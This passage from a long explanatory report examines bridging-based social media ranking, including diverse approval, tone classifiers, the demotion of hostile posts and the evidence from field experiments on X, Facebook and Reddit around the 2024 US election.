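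The most direct method counts positive reactions from each group and favours posts that do well in both. Ovadya illustrates it with two invented parties, green and blue. A green user's feed starts with the only post that members of both parties liked, even though a blue member wrote it, and ends with the most divisive one. Ovadya and Luke Thorburn later warned in *Bridging Systems* (2023) that such a simple illustration understates how sophisticated both engagement ranking and bridging can be.

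This method relies on reactions instead of words, so it works for videos and in any language. Ovadya considers this important because people in many of the regions where ranking does the most harm speak languages that software handles badly.

Some evidence links politically mixed audiences to higher-quality news sites. Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020), in *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, combined experts' ratings of news sites with the browsing records of 6,890 Americans. Sites with more extreme and less politically diverse audiences had lower journalistic standards. However, people may visit sites they don't approve of, and a reliable site can still publish a divisive article.

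Counting reactions does not work for a new post, which has none yet, and organised accounts can fake broad support by posing as members of both sides.

A language model can estimate approval as soon as somebody posts. Stray and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for Diverse Approval, their method of scoring a post by the lower of its two ratings. A post needed a rating of at least 3 for both parties, on a scale from 1 to 5. The software replaced the posts on political or social issues in the user's feed with recent posts from a stock drawn mainly from news outlets with little partisan slant, civil society groups and elected officials.

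This approach depends on how accurately the model predicts whether Republicans and Democrats would approve of a post. The team did not systematically test those predictions, though it did test the classifier that identified political and social posts, which agreed with human labels 89.3% of the time. The model's ratings may reflect a caricature of the average Republican. The model also rated only the text of each post, while real readers react to the author too, and the same sentence about border security can please or infuriate them depending on which politician wrote it. Asking a few hundred Republicans and Democrats to rate a sample of the posts would show how accurate the model's ratings are.

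### Rewarding tone instead of agreement

A post can have a good tone without winning agreement. A courteous, carefully reasoned case for banning abortion would score well on tone, but most supporters of abortion rights would not approve of it. A crude rant about an airline that loses luggage would score badly on tone, but people in both parties might love it. A platform has reason to reward the first post if it wants people to argue better, and the second if it wants to show them what they have in common.

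The best-known tools for scoring tone come from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective API. Jigsaw has added experimental classifiers for what it calls bridging attributes, which include curiosity, compassion, reasoning, affinity and personal stories. It trained them by fine-tuning a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model on human ratings of 11,973 comments from sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia and The New York Times.

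Stray and colleagues built two rankings from these classifiers. One sorts posts and comments by a weighted average of the bridging attributes. The other also subtracts points for bad qualities:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Toxicity here covers insults and attacks on people's identity. "Persuasion" seems to mean manipulative rhetoric, which the team measured with classifiers for scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The three scores usually rose and fell together, so the team averaged them to avoid counting much the same thing three times.

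The subtraction can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a moving personal story blames immigrants in general for one man's crime, and scores 0.50 for bridging, 0.50 for persuasion and 0.30 for toxicity. Another post asks how asylum claims work and scores 0.35, 0.05 and 0.05 on the same measures. The story ranks first on bridging attributes alone, but the subtraction lowers its score to 0.10 and the question's to 0.30, so the question ranks first.

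These classifiers need no information about users, so they suit small forums as well as large platforms. A platform can also tell people which qualities it rewards. But the classifiers are easy to game. Goldberg and colleagues expect that people would learn to write sarcastic questions that pass for curiosity, or add a sympathetic phrase to a cruel remark. The classifiers were also trained on comments, so they may be less accurate on other kinds of post. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, photos and videos without text kept their place in the feed because the software had no text to score.

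A platform can also leave most of the feed alone and only move hostile posts down. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide for researchers, describes scoring posts with anything from a list of keywords to a language model, then making hostile political ones harder to reach. The scoring criteria can come from surveys in which political scientists ask people whether they support partisan violence, oppose cooperation between the parties or would break democratic rules to win. A language model can check whether a post expresses such attitudes. In 2023, a team led by Chenyan Jia proposed a ranking that moves a post lower the more of these attitudes it expresses.

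Demotion requires assuming only that some posts harm relations between the parties, not that others improve them. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as hostile. A post that accuses a governor of trying to overturn an election may be partisan abuse or an accurate warning, and the text alone is often not enough to tell which. If one party's politicians break democratic rules more often, a classifier that penalises angry accusations would mostly demote the other party's complaints.

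### Posts that defy party stereotypes

People tend to think their opponents are more extreme and more alike than they are. Challenging Stereotypes, one of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested, tries to correct this by showing posts in which someone takes a position that readers wouldn't expect. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for such posts, guided by examples such as a Democratic politician who rejects reparations for African Americans and the news that Texas produces more solar energy than California.

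The software gave each post a score from 0 to 1 for how much it challenged stereotypes. It also gave the post a personal score for each user by comparing the user's answers on nine issues, such as abortion and climate change, with the positions taken in the post and in other posts from the same source. The personal score was high if the user agreed with the source but only partly with the post, or the other way round. For example, a conservative might see an outlet she trusts argue for more immigration. The final score was the higher of the two.

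Posts also had to pass filters against outrage, conspiracy theories, gloom, triviality and strong partisanship. The software then replaced the most political fifth of the user's feed with posts that passed, alternating between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning ones.

The filters matter because a post can be surprising without promoting goodwill. A post by a Republican denouncing Donald Trump defies a stereotype, but Democrats may enjoy it as an attack on the other party, and Republicans may dismiss its author as a traitor. A selection of true posts can also mislead. If a feed shows liberal critics of immigration every day, readers may overestimate how common they are.

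### How the formula changes the order

Methods based on approval need a rule for combining the two sides. Suppose a platform has two equal groups, left and right, and knows what share of each would approve of three political posts (all the numbers are invented):

| Post | Left | Right | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jibe at a conservative senator | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
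| Summary of a school funding bill | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Argument for lower fuel taxes | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

The sum measures popularity and puts the jibe first, because the left likes it more than the right dislikes it. The product and the minimum put the summary first and the jibe last.

The product again penalizes lopsided support less than the minimum does. If the right's approval of the jibe rose from 0.10 to 0.20, the jibe would have the same product as the summary, but its minimum would still be half the summary's.

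As on Polis, group size doesn't affect the product or the minimum. If 80% of users were on the left, a ranker that added up everyone's approval would score the jibe even further above the summary (74% to 44%), but the last two columns of the table wouldn't change.

No large platform is likely to drop engagement altogether, so a realistic score would be a blend:

score = (1 − w) × predicted engagement + w × lower approval rate

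Here w is the weight on bridging. If predicted engagement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.60 for the jibe, 0.35 for the summary and 0.40 for the tax argument, the order changes at each step:

| Weight on bridging | Jibe | Summary | Tax argument | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.350 | 0.400 | Jibe, tax argument, summary |
| 25% | 0.475 | 0.363 | 0.350 | Jibe, summary, tax argument |
| 50% | 0.350 | 0.375 | 0.300 | Summary, jibe, tax argument |
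| 75% | 0.225 | 0.388 | 0.250 | Summary, tax argument, jibe |

The summary ranks above the jibe once the weight on bridging passes about 45%. If the platform used the product instead of the minimum, the weight would have to pass about 74%, because the two posts' products are closer together than their minimums. A company using the product could therefore truthfully say that bridging made up half of its formula while the jibe stayed at the top of the feed.

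### Why a recipe can outrank politics

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of how bridging would change a feed's contents, using 70 million web addresses that people had shared on Facebook. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, they found that a simple version of bridging can put links from better sources at the top but can also push down links about controversial topics.

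For example, suppose 60% of the left and 15% of the right approve of a political post, while 30% of the left and 32% of the right approve of a recipe.

| Post | Left | Right | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political post | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.15 |
| Recipe | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.096 | 0.30 |

If the two groups are the same size, more people approve of the political post (37.5% overall, against 31%), but the recipe scores higher on the product of the two groups' approval rates and much higher on the minimum. It can do so without having to help anyone understand their opponents, because cooking doesn't divide the left from the right, whereas even a fair-minded post about abortion or Gaza will lose approval from people who dislike its conclusion.

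When a feed has far more candidates than anyone will scroll through, ranking a post low enough has much the same effect as censoring it, though "censors" is a strong word because the post stays on the platform. The study analysed links that people had already shared, so it doesn't show how users or publishers would respond to a feed ranked this way.

### Ranking within topics

Milli and colleagues suggest that bridging may need to take topics into account if a platform wants to keep them all represented. The platform could compare each post only with others on the same topic. If the average product is 0.06 for political posts and 0.12 for recipes, the political post scores 1.5 times its topic's average and the recipe 0.8 times, so the political post ranks first. The platform could instead reserve a share of the feed for each topic and use bridging only to choose the posts within that share.

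Diverse Approval replaced political and social posts with others of the same broad kind, and added more of them if they made up less than 15% of the feed. This kept recipes from displacing politics. But the software treated politics as a single topic, so a post about repairing bridges could still replace one about abortion.

Ranking within topics will put more contested subjects in the feed than simple bridging does, and probably more hostility. On a subject where nearly every post is an insult, the best available post may be only slightly less insulting than the rest. The platform could require a minimum approval from both sides, but the most divisive subjects would then disappear from the feed again.

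Someone also has to draw the boundaries between topics. Posts about abortion will usually rank below advice about sleep if both count as "health", but will keep their place if abortion is a separate topic. If the platform reserves space for each topic, it has to decide how much politics people should see, which is hard to present as neutral.

### Blandness and the status quo

The Facebook study supports the common objection that bridging favours bland content. Goldberg and colleagues also warn that generic, broadly appealing posts could crowd out meaningful discussion. Ovadya and Thorburn accept this risk, noting that promoting puppy videos would increase diverse approval without improving political debate. They suggest combining approval with other signals that reward depth, but leave open which ones. Goldberg and colleagues similarly expect that the best results will need both approval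 from varied users and some measure of the text's quality. Puppy videos would lose their advantage if a platform required a good score for reasoning as well as approval from both sides.

Another objection is that bridging protects the status quo. New ideas often start with little support. Suppose 30% of the left and 5% of the right approve of a post calling for radical reform, and 40% of each side approve of a post defending the present law. Every formula above ranks the defence first, but the gap is much wider under the bridging formulas. The reform post's score is 44% of the defence's using the sum, but only 13% using the minimum and 9% using the product.

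In Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023), Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is not meant to end conflict, which they say is often a key driver of political and social change. Ovadya also argues that no ranking is neutral, so critics should compare bridging with chronological and engagement-based feeds.

This is a good answer to the objection that bridging is uniquely manipulative. It is a weaker answer to the reformers, who may need anger to mobilise supporters before they can persuade opponents. If they make their case without contempt, demoting hostile posts would hurt them less than rewarding agreement would. A feed that gave bridging a modest weight would also leave more room for unpopular ideas than one that ranked by bridging alone.

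### Minorities

Bridging between two parties can disadvantage people who are a minority in both. Suppose one user in twenty on each side is disabled. If 90% of disabled users and 20% of everyone else approve of a post about wheelchair access, it has the approval of 23.5% of each side and ranks below the recipe. If 2% of disabled users and half of everyone else approve of a post that mocks disabled people, it has the approval of about 48% of each side and ranks above both.

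The platform could treat disabled users as a third group. The results would then depend on the formula (assuming that disabled users like the recipe about as much as others do):

| Post | Other users, left | Other users, right | Disabled users | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair access | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Recipe | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Mockery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

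Both formulas now rank the mockery last. The minimum gives the minority only a veto, so the post about access still ranks below the recipe. The product also counts the minority's enthusiasm, so it ranks the post about access first.

Adding groups doesn't fully solve the problem, because the platform would have to know or guess who is disabled, gay or Muslim, and many people would rightly object to that. It would also have to decide which minorities to include. Methods that find divisions automatically don't help, because they look for the main ways users differ and can miss smaller ones. Even on Community Notes, a single axis misses much of the disagreement over trust in institutions.

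In Nieman Lab, Thorburn and Ovadya ask whether bridging might amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones, but they don't answer the question. Elsewhere they say that designers may need to limit which kinds of bridging a platform rewards, so that it doesn't promote prejudices that both sides share. If so, agreement across parties is not enough to make a post worth promoting.

Ranking by tone can also be unfair to people who have been mistreated, since they may have good reason to sound angry. Newspapers including The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal have used Perspective API to filter or reorder readers' comments, according to *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*. If one group's comments tend to be angrier, its views can disappear from the top of the page even though nobody meant to exclude them.

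Voting theory has a safeguard called justified representation. If a page has room for 20 comments, then whenever a twentieth of the readers all approve of the same comment, at least one of those readers must approve of something on the page. The platform doesn't need to know who these readers are, only what they approve of. The guarantee is weak because one satisfied reader in each such group is enough to meet it. It also suits a shared page better than a personal feed. A personal feed can show disabled users a post about wheelchair access regardless of what others think of it, but other users may still not see disabled users' views.

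### Trials at Facebook and X

Facebook tested diverse approval on comments, not on the main feed, according to internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked in 2021. The experiments favoured comments that drew positive reactions from people whom World2Vec placed far apart. Goldberg and colleagues report that the change reduced polarising content, views of bullying comments and violations of Facebook's rules. Users considered political comments with this kind of support "healthier" and "good for the community". Thorburn and Ovadya add that such comments were "much less likely" to be reported for bullying, hate or inciting violence.

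The company also saw gains when it promoted content from people whose earlier posts had won diverse approval. This helps with ranking new posts, because an author's record is available before anyone reacts. But it could entrench established authors, since newcomers have no record.

Together, the changes raised comment views by 0.69%, or about seven per thousand. That is a meaningful gain at Facebook's size, and it suggests that bridging doesn't have to reduce activity. But comments are easier to rank this way than a feed, because everyone reading them has already opened the same post, so a comment about recipes can't easily displace one about immigration. Facebook also judged success by its usual measures of quality and rule-breaking, which don't measure whether people felt any warmer towards their opponents.

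Meta added diverse engagement to its comment ranking in 2021, according to Goldberg and colleagues. It is unclear how much it matters now. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes software that predicts which comments are most likely to interest a user, based on factors such as the comments' relevance and popularity and the user's recent activity. That description doesn't establish whether diverse engagement is still a factor.

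Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025) describes a test on ordinary posts that X began in June 2025. When the early likes on a post met certain conditions, X asked a small group of Community Notes contributors in the United States to rate it and give reasons, such as that it was funny or brought people together on a polarising subject. X chose some of the contributors because their past ratings showed a range of viewpoints, and the rest at random. It planned to use their answers to develop an open-source algorithm for finding posts that people with different perspectives like.

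Asking for reasons improves on counting likes because it could help separate a joke that everyone enjoys from a political argument that wins over opponents. Keith Coleman, the X executive in charge, said the company's data showed "quite a lot of agreement, even on controversial issues" and that the project could "change the world".

The test itself was much more modest. According to Social Media Today, X said that the ratings would not affect how many people saw a post, though they might later help to "spotlight" posts liked by people who normally disagree. More than a year later, the published weights for X's main feed included none for approval across viewpoints, so a like from an opponent counted no more than a like from a friend.

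## Field experiments with reranked feeds

Facebook's trials of diverse approval did not measure how users felt about their political opponents. Outside researchers have since measured this by reordering people's real feeds. Two large experiments around the 2024 US election found small improvements in how users felt about the other side. The evidence is better for moving hostile posts down than for diverse approval, which made no detectable difference to polarisation.

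### How a browser extension reorders a feed

Both experiments relied on a browser extension, a small program added to a browser such as Chrome. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* explains how it works on X. When a user opens her feed, X sends her browser a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts the batch before it appears and sends the text to the researchers' server, which scores the posts and returns them in a new order. The page then displays that order as if X had chosen it. She can still like, repost and answer the posts, because they are ordinary posts on X.

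In the first of the two experiments, scoring the posts added about three seconds when people opened the feed, but later batches loaded in the background while they read. Only 24 of 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards. The control group's posts went through the same process but came back in their original order, so everyone waited equally long.

Researchers who work this way need the user's consent but not the company's. The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 could test only changes Meta had approved beforehand, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Martin Saveski, who helped develop the method, told Scientific American that "only the platforms have had the power to shape and understand these algorithms."

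The extension doesn't work in phone apps, where most people read social media. It also has no access to the thousands of posts that X considered and rejected. If X's ranker favours engaging posts, a calmer ranking has to start from a selection that is already engaging. Researchers can add posts from elsewhere, but they have to find suitable ones themselves. Because the extension changes the feeds of scattered individuals, experiments with it can't show what would happen if all their friends had the new feed too.

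### Hostile posts moved up and down on X

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans. They described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). *Science* published a revised version in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

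A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. By that measure, about a third of the political posts people saw were hostile, and these posts made up roughly a tenth of everything in their feeds.

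The team ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. Everyone used their normal feed for three days, then the treated groups used a changed feed for the next seven.

In the first experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts down. It multiplied a post's position by the number of attitudes it expressed and then by ten, so a post in third place that expressed five attitudes would drop 150 places. People could still reach these posts by scrolling far down, but the treated group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than its control group.

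In the second experiment, with 529 people, the extension inserted hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants from the same party. The treated group saw 23% more hostile posts than its control group. The table gives the effects, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
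| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these effects are statistically significant, though the two in the first row are barely so. The margin of error for the 2.11-degree effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. But the two experiments involved different people, and chance alone would rarely produce a significant result in the predicted direction in both. The effects did not differ detectably between Democrats and Republicans.

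The two effects were about the same size, which is odd because the first treatment changed people's exposure four times as much as the second. The inserted posts may have been more hostile than average, since they came from the hundred highest-scoring candidates. The estimates are also imprecise enough that the true effects could differ a lot.

The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief. They appeared in the answers people gave while scrolling, but the final survey, which asked about emotions over the previous week, found no significant change. Neither treatment affected how calm or excited people felt. Warmth towards the other party still differed the day after the experiment, but nobody measured it after that.

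### What the calmer feed cost X

In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. People whose feeds showed fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group. They reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%, and opened X about as often as the control group. The Decoder reports that in the published version, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts.

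These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the differences in the first version also pointed towards less engagement, and it warned that a larger study might detect them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues likewise found that people spent less time on Facebook when an extension hid toxic text. Moving hostile posts down probably reduces activity on X, but not by much.

An additional analysis found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. An engagement ranker might therefore promote hostile posts partly because so many of them are political. If so, a platform would lose less engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones than by showing less politics. The team had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

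### How far the result applies

The participants were well suited to showing an effect. The team paid them $20 and asked them to use X every day on a computer. It excluded anyone whose feed contained less than 5% political posts, about a quarter of the people screened. Two-thirds of those who finished were Democrats. The experiment also took place during a heated campaign, when hostile posts were common.

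Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025) includes comments from two outside experts. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, praised the method but said it was unclear how long the effects last or whether they influence voting. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University in Rome thought the study helped explain why earlier experiments had conflicting results. He argued that changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas changing the amount of animosity has a measurable effect. This fits the Meta experiment on like-minded sources, which barely reduced incivility.

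### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested a wider range of changes for much longer. They chose three of their five rankings through a contest, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, in which academic judges assessed proposals from other researchers. They added two of their own, which rely on classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw partly funded those two, and several of its staff co-authored the paper.

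Add News, one of the contest winners, added posts from 95 reliable news outlets to people's feeds without removing anything. Moderate outlets received half of the weight, and left-leaning and right-leaning outlets received a quarter each. The software picked stories similar to what the user had already been reading and limited them to 15% of the posts in her feed each day.

The table gives each ranking's effect on the index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations, so a negative number means less polarisation.

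| Ranking | What it did | People | Effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as curiosity or compassion | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.052 to +0.022 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved toxic or manipulative ones down | 1,400 | −0.042 | −0.075 to −0.009 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.057 to +0.017 |
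| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.046 to +0.024 |
| Add News | Added posts from reliable news outlets | 1,444 | −0.044 | −0.077 to −0.011 |
| All five together | | 6,980 | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

Another 2,729 people formed the control group. (The groups add up to slightly more than the study's 9,386 participants because they include about 320 people who did not complete the first survey.)

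The changes were large enough that people could have noticed them. The two Jigsaw-based rankings moved the average post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

The extension ran for about six months, but the rankings had been running for about three to four and a half months by the last survey. The Jigsaw-based rankings began on 6 September 2024. The other three began on 5 or 6 October, except on Facebook, where they began on 21 October. The team surveyed people when they joined, in the week before the election, and shortly before the inauguration in January.

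### The pooled result

The researchers compared how each treated person's answers changed over time with how the control group's did. To use invented numbers, if the gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by 3 degrees in the treated groups and by 1.5 in the control group, the estimated effect would be a fall of 1.5 degrees. The comparison matters because an election can change everyone's feelings at once.

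With all five rankings pooled, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the thermometer gap, one of its components, narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People seem to have warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own by similar amounts (0.025 and 0.028 standard deviations), though neither change was significant on its own. If so, only about half of the improvement came from people feeling warmer towards the other party.

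The rankings had no significant overall effect on empathy with the other party, well-being, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about how much opponents support it. The effect on news knowledge may have differed by party. Republicans scored 0.147 standard deviations lower on the headline test, while Democrats scored slightly higher. But the researchers compared many subgroups, so some differences like this will arise by chance.

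They also report that trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The survey question ran from 0 ("most people can be trusted") to 100 ("you can't be too careful"), so this result is correct only if the team reversed the scale before the analysis.

Users' reported experiences worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064) accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike seeing their preconceptions contradicted, and that these rankings may have replaced posts that users valued. The last explanation does not fit Add News, which replaced no posts, and Diverse Approval replaced many posts without measurably worsening users' experiences.

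### How strong the evidence is

The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had affected none of them, and the outcomes were unrelated, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test for significance. The fall in polarisation passes that test but would fail a strict correction for ten outcomes. The decline in user experience would remain significant after that correction. The evidence that the new feeds were slightly worse for users is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarisation.

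There are still good reasons to think the fall in polarisation is real. The team committed to the pooled comparison before the rankings began, four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarisation, and the experiment on X also found that less hostility in a feed improves feelings. All five estimates are also in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the rankings share one control group. If that group happened to become more polarised by chance, all five rankings would look better at once.

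The survey results also come from fewer people than the headline sample. About 17,000 people installed the extension, and 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. Only 53% of that group, or roughly 5,000 people, answered either of the later surveys. Each ranking's result therefore comes from comparing about 750 treated people with about 1,450 in the control group.

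The many departures probably did not distort the comparison. People who left early can't have been reacting to the new rankings, because the team kept everyone's feed in its original order for the first two weeks. Later, people answered the surveys at nearly the same rate in every group. The results also barely changed when the team required people to have kept the extension for two days or two weeks instead of one week.

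The results describe a limited group of people. Participants were willing to keep an extension on their computer for months in return for $10 and a chance to win $500, and they said they did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. This imbalance may not matter much, since the estimated fall in polarisation was similar for Republicans (0.032) and Democrats (0.026).

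The result may depend on whether people used X. Among those who had not used it in the two weeks before their feeds changed, the estimated fall was only 0.015 standard deviations and not significant. This estimate is based on only about half of the survey responses, so it could be smaller by chance.

### Which rankings worked

Only two rankings, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Add News", had significant effects on polarisation by themselves. The margins of error overlap too much to establish that either worked better than the other rankings. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that they could not statistically distinguish the two Jigsaw-based rankings from each other. Chance could also easily explain the difference between the better of those two and "Diverse Approval".

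The case for moving toxic posts down is stronger because a second experiment supports it. Piccardi and colleagues used a different classifier on different people and found that demoting hostile posts improved feelings. Of the five rankings in the larger experiment, the one that demoted toxic posts has the best balance of results, because it had the largest estimated effect on trust and did not significantly worsen people's experiences.

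Add News reduced polarisation about as much but was the worst for user experience. It was originally meant to make people better informed, but its users did no better than the control group at telling real headlines from false ones. The test had only five headlines, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

### Diverse approval

Of the five rankings, Diverse Approval was the closest to Ovadya's original proposal and had the smallest estimated effect on polarisation. This is disappointing for advocates of bridging, but the margin of error runs from a small rise to a fall of 0.046 standard deviations, which is larger than the estimated effect of any of the five.

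The ranking had been running for under four weeks on X and Reddit, and only eight days on Facebook, when the first follow-up survey began. That survey supplied about 60% of the later responses. A fault also kept the ranking from working until 21 October for people who reached X through the old twitter.com address. The team then widened its range of news sources and later removed posts about local politics. But Add News started at the same time and had a significant effect, so the late start can't fully explain the difference.

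The test also depended on a language model's untested predictions of what each party would like. A platform with data on how each side reacts might choose better posts. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against diverse approval in general, but it also does not support the claim that diverse approval reduces polarisation.

Diverse Approval had one clear drawback, which was that people used X less. Their time there fell by half a minute per day, or about a sixth, and their likes, shares and other actions fell by about a quarter. One possible reason is that the software drew from the same stock of posts for everybody, regardless of their interests. Challenging Stereotypes also replaced political posts, but it chose some of the new ones to suit each user's views, and time on X rose in that group.

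### Time spent on each platform

The table gives each ranking's effect on daily use, in minutes, averaged over all participants, including those who rarely used the platform. "N.s." marks estimates that are not significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.30 (n.s.) | +0.15 (n.s.) | −0.19 (n.s.) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
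| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 (n.s.) |
| Diverse Approval | +0.06 (n.s.) | −0.51 | +0.01 (n.s.) |
| Add News | −0.38 | +0.19 (n.s.) | −0.04 (n.s.) |
| Average daily use | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Stray and colleagues report that, overall, people spent 0.37 minutes less per day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one for the company, so a change that is good for society may not hurt the company. This would be important because people usually assume that any move away from engagement ranking reduces the time users spend on a platform.

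The pooled figures may not describe all five rankings, however. The supplement gives almost the same numbers for the two Jigsaw-based rankings alone. A plain average of the five estimates is only 0.13 minutes for X and a fall of 0.29 minutes for Facebook. One likely reason is that the statistical model compares people whose treatment started on the same day but assigns most of the control group an early start date. The three rankings that began in October would then have almost no control group to be compared with, so they would barely affect the pooled result.

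Chance differences between the groups may also have contributed. Before any feeds changed, the control group spent more time on X than the treated groups (6.5 minutes a day against 5.6) and less on Facebook (10.4 against 11.4). These differences were not significant, but if people's use later returned towards its usual level, the treated groups would seem to gain time on X and lose it on Facebook even if the rankings had no effect. This can't explain the fall on Reddit.

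A few heavy users strongly influence the average time spent on X. Among participants with recorded use of X, the average was about six minutes a day, while the median was around 13 seconds. The finding that a less toxic feed increases time on X is promising, but it needs to be tested in a second experiment, particularly since the earlier experiment on X suggested the opposite.

### Comparison with other ways of reducing polarisation

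Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree result with the 2.1 degrees from the experiment on X. The comparison overstates the relative effect of their rankings, because only their figure includes reduced warmth towards people's own party. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from greater warmth towards the other party, the comparable figure is around 0.7 degrees, or a third of the effect on X.

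The smaller effect in the larger study is not surprising. Many of its participants saw little politics, and the average participant spent less than nine minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser. For the experiment on X, the researchers chose people whose feeds were political. These participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, and nearly all the hostile posts disappeared from their feeds.

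In an experiment published in 2021, Levy tested a simpler method, asking people to follow news outlets from the other side. Stray and colleagues report that this reduced polarisation by 0.96 degrees, or about 0.03 standard deviations. That is close to the effect of Add News, although Levy's participants had to choose the outlets themselves. However, Piccardi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, so adding posts from the other side may not be enough to reduce it.

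All of these effects are much smaller than the average of 5.4 degrees for one-off treatments reported in a 2025 meta-analysis (a study that combines earlier results) by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood. They doubted that anyone could deliver such treatments to whole populations.

A small lasting effect can be worth more than a large brief one. Suppose a conversation with an opponent improves someone's feelings by 5.4 degrees for two weeks, and then the effect disappears. The improvement averages about 0.2 degrees over a year. A feed that keeps the gap 1.5 degrees lower all year has about seven times the average effect, and nobody has to organise a conversation.

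This argument assumes that the feed's effect lasts as long as the ranking does. Stray and colleagues think it would, because industry experience suggests that users adjust to a new algorithm within about three months and their study ran longer. But their estimate combines two surveys, and the first took place between one and nine weeks after the rankings began. They do not report separate results for each survey, so the effect could have been growing or fading by January.

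### Why full adoption might have a larger effect

Stray and colleagues expect that a ranking would reduce polarisation more if a platform applied it to everyone. The simplest reason is that their extension didn't change the feeds on people's phones. Someone who did only 30% of her social media use on a computer still got most of what she saw from the ordinary ranker.

They also expect users to affect one another's feeds. In research they cite, less polarised people liked and shared posts that were less polarising, so each person's new feed could slightly improve her friends' feeds. Finally, politicians, journalists and other prominent authors might write more constructively if constructive posts ranked higher.

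These reasons are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. Changing the phone feed too might add to the effect, or it might make little difference because people had already seen enough of the new feed on their computers. If a platform applied Add News or Challenging Stereotypes on every device, any benefit might grow, but so might the drop in user experience. Users who dislike the new feed could also leave, which participants in a paid study have less reason to do.

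## How a change of ranking would affect creators and platforms

When Facebook changed its ranking for everyone in 2018, publishers and political parties changed what they posted. Ovadya's case for bridging depends on creators responding in this way, but experiments that change the feeds of only scattered volunteers can't measure that response. They also can't measure how one user's reactions alter the ranking that other users see, or show whether a company would keep a new ranking after the researchers left.

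### Publishers and parties after 2018

Facebook's 2018 ranking change began as a kind of prosocial ranking, since the company said it wanted to strengthen ties between friends and family. But it measured those ties largely by counting comments, reactions and reshares. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe what followed. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of their successful posts, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding readers.

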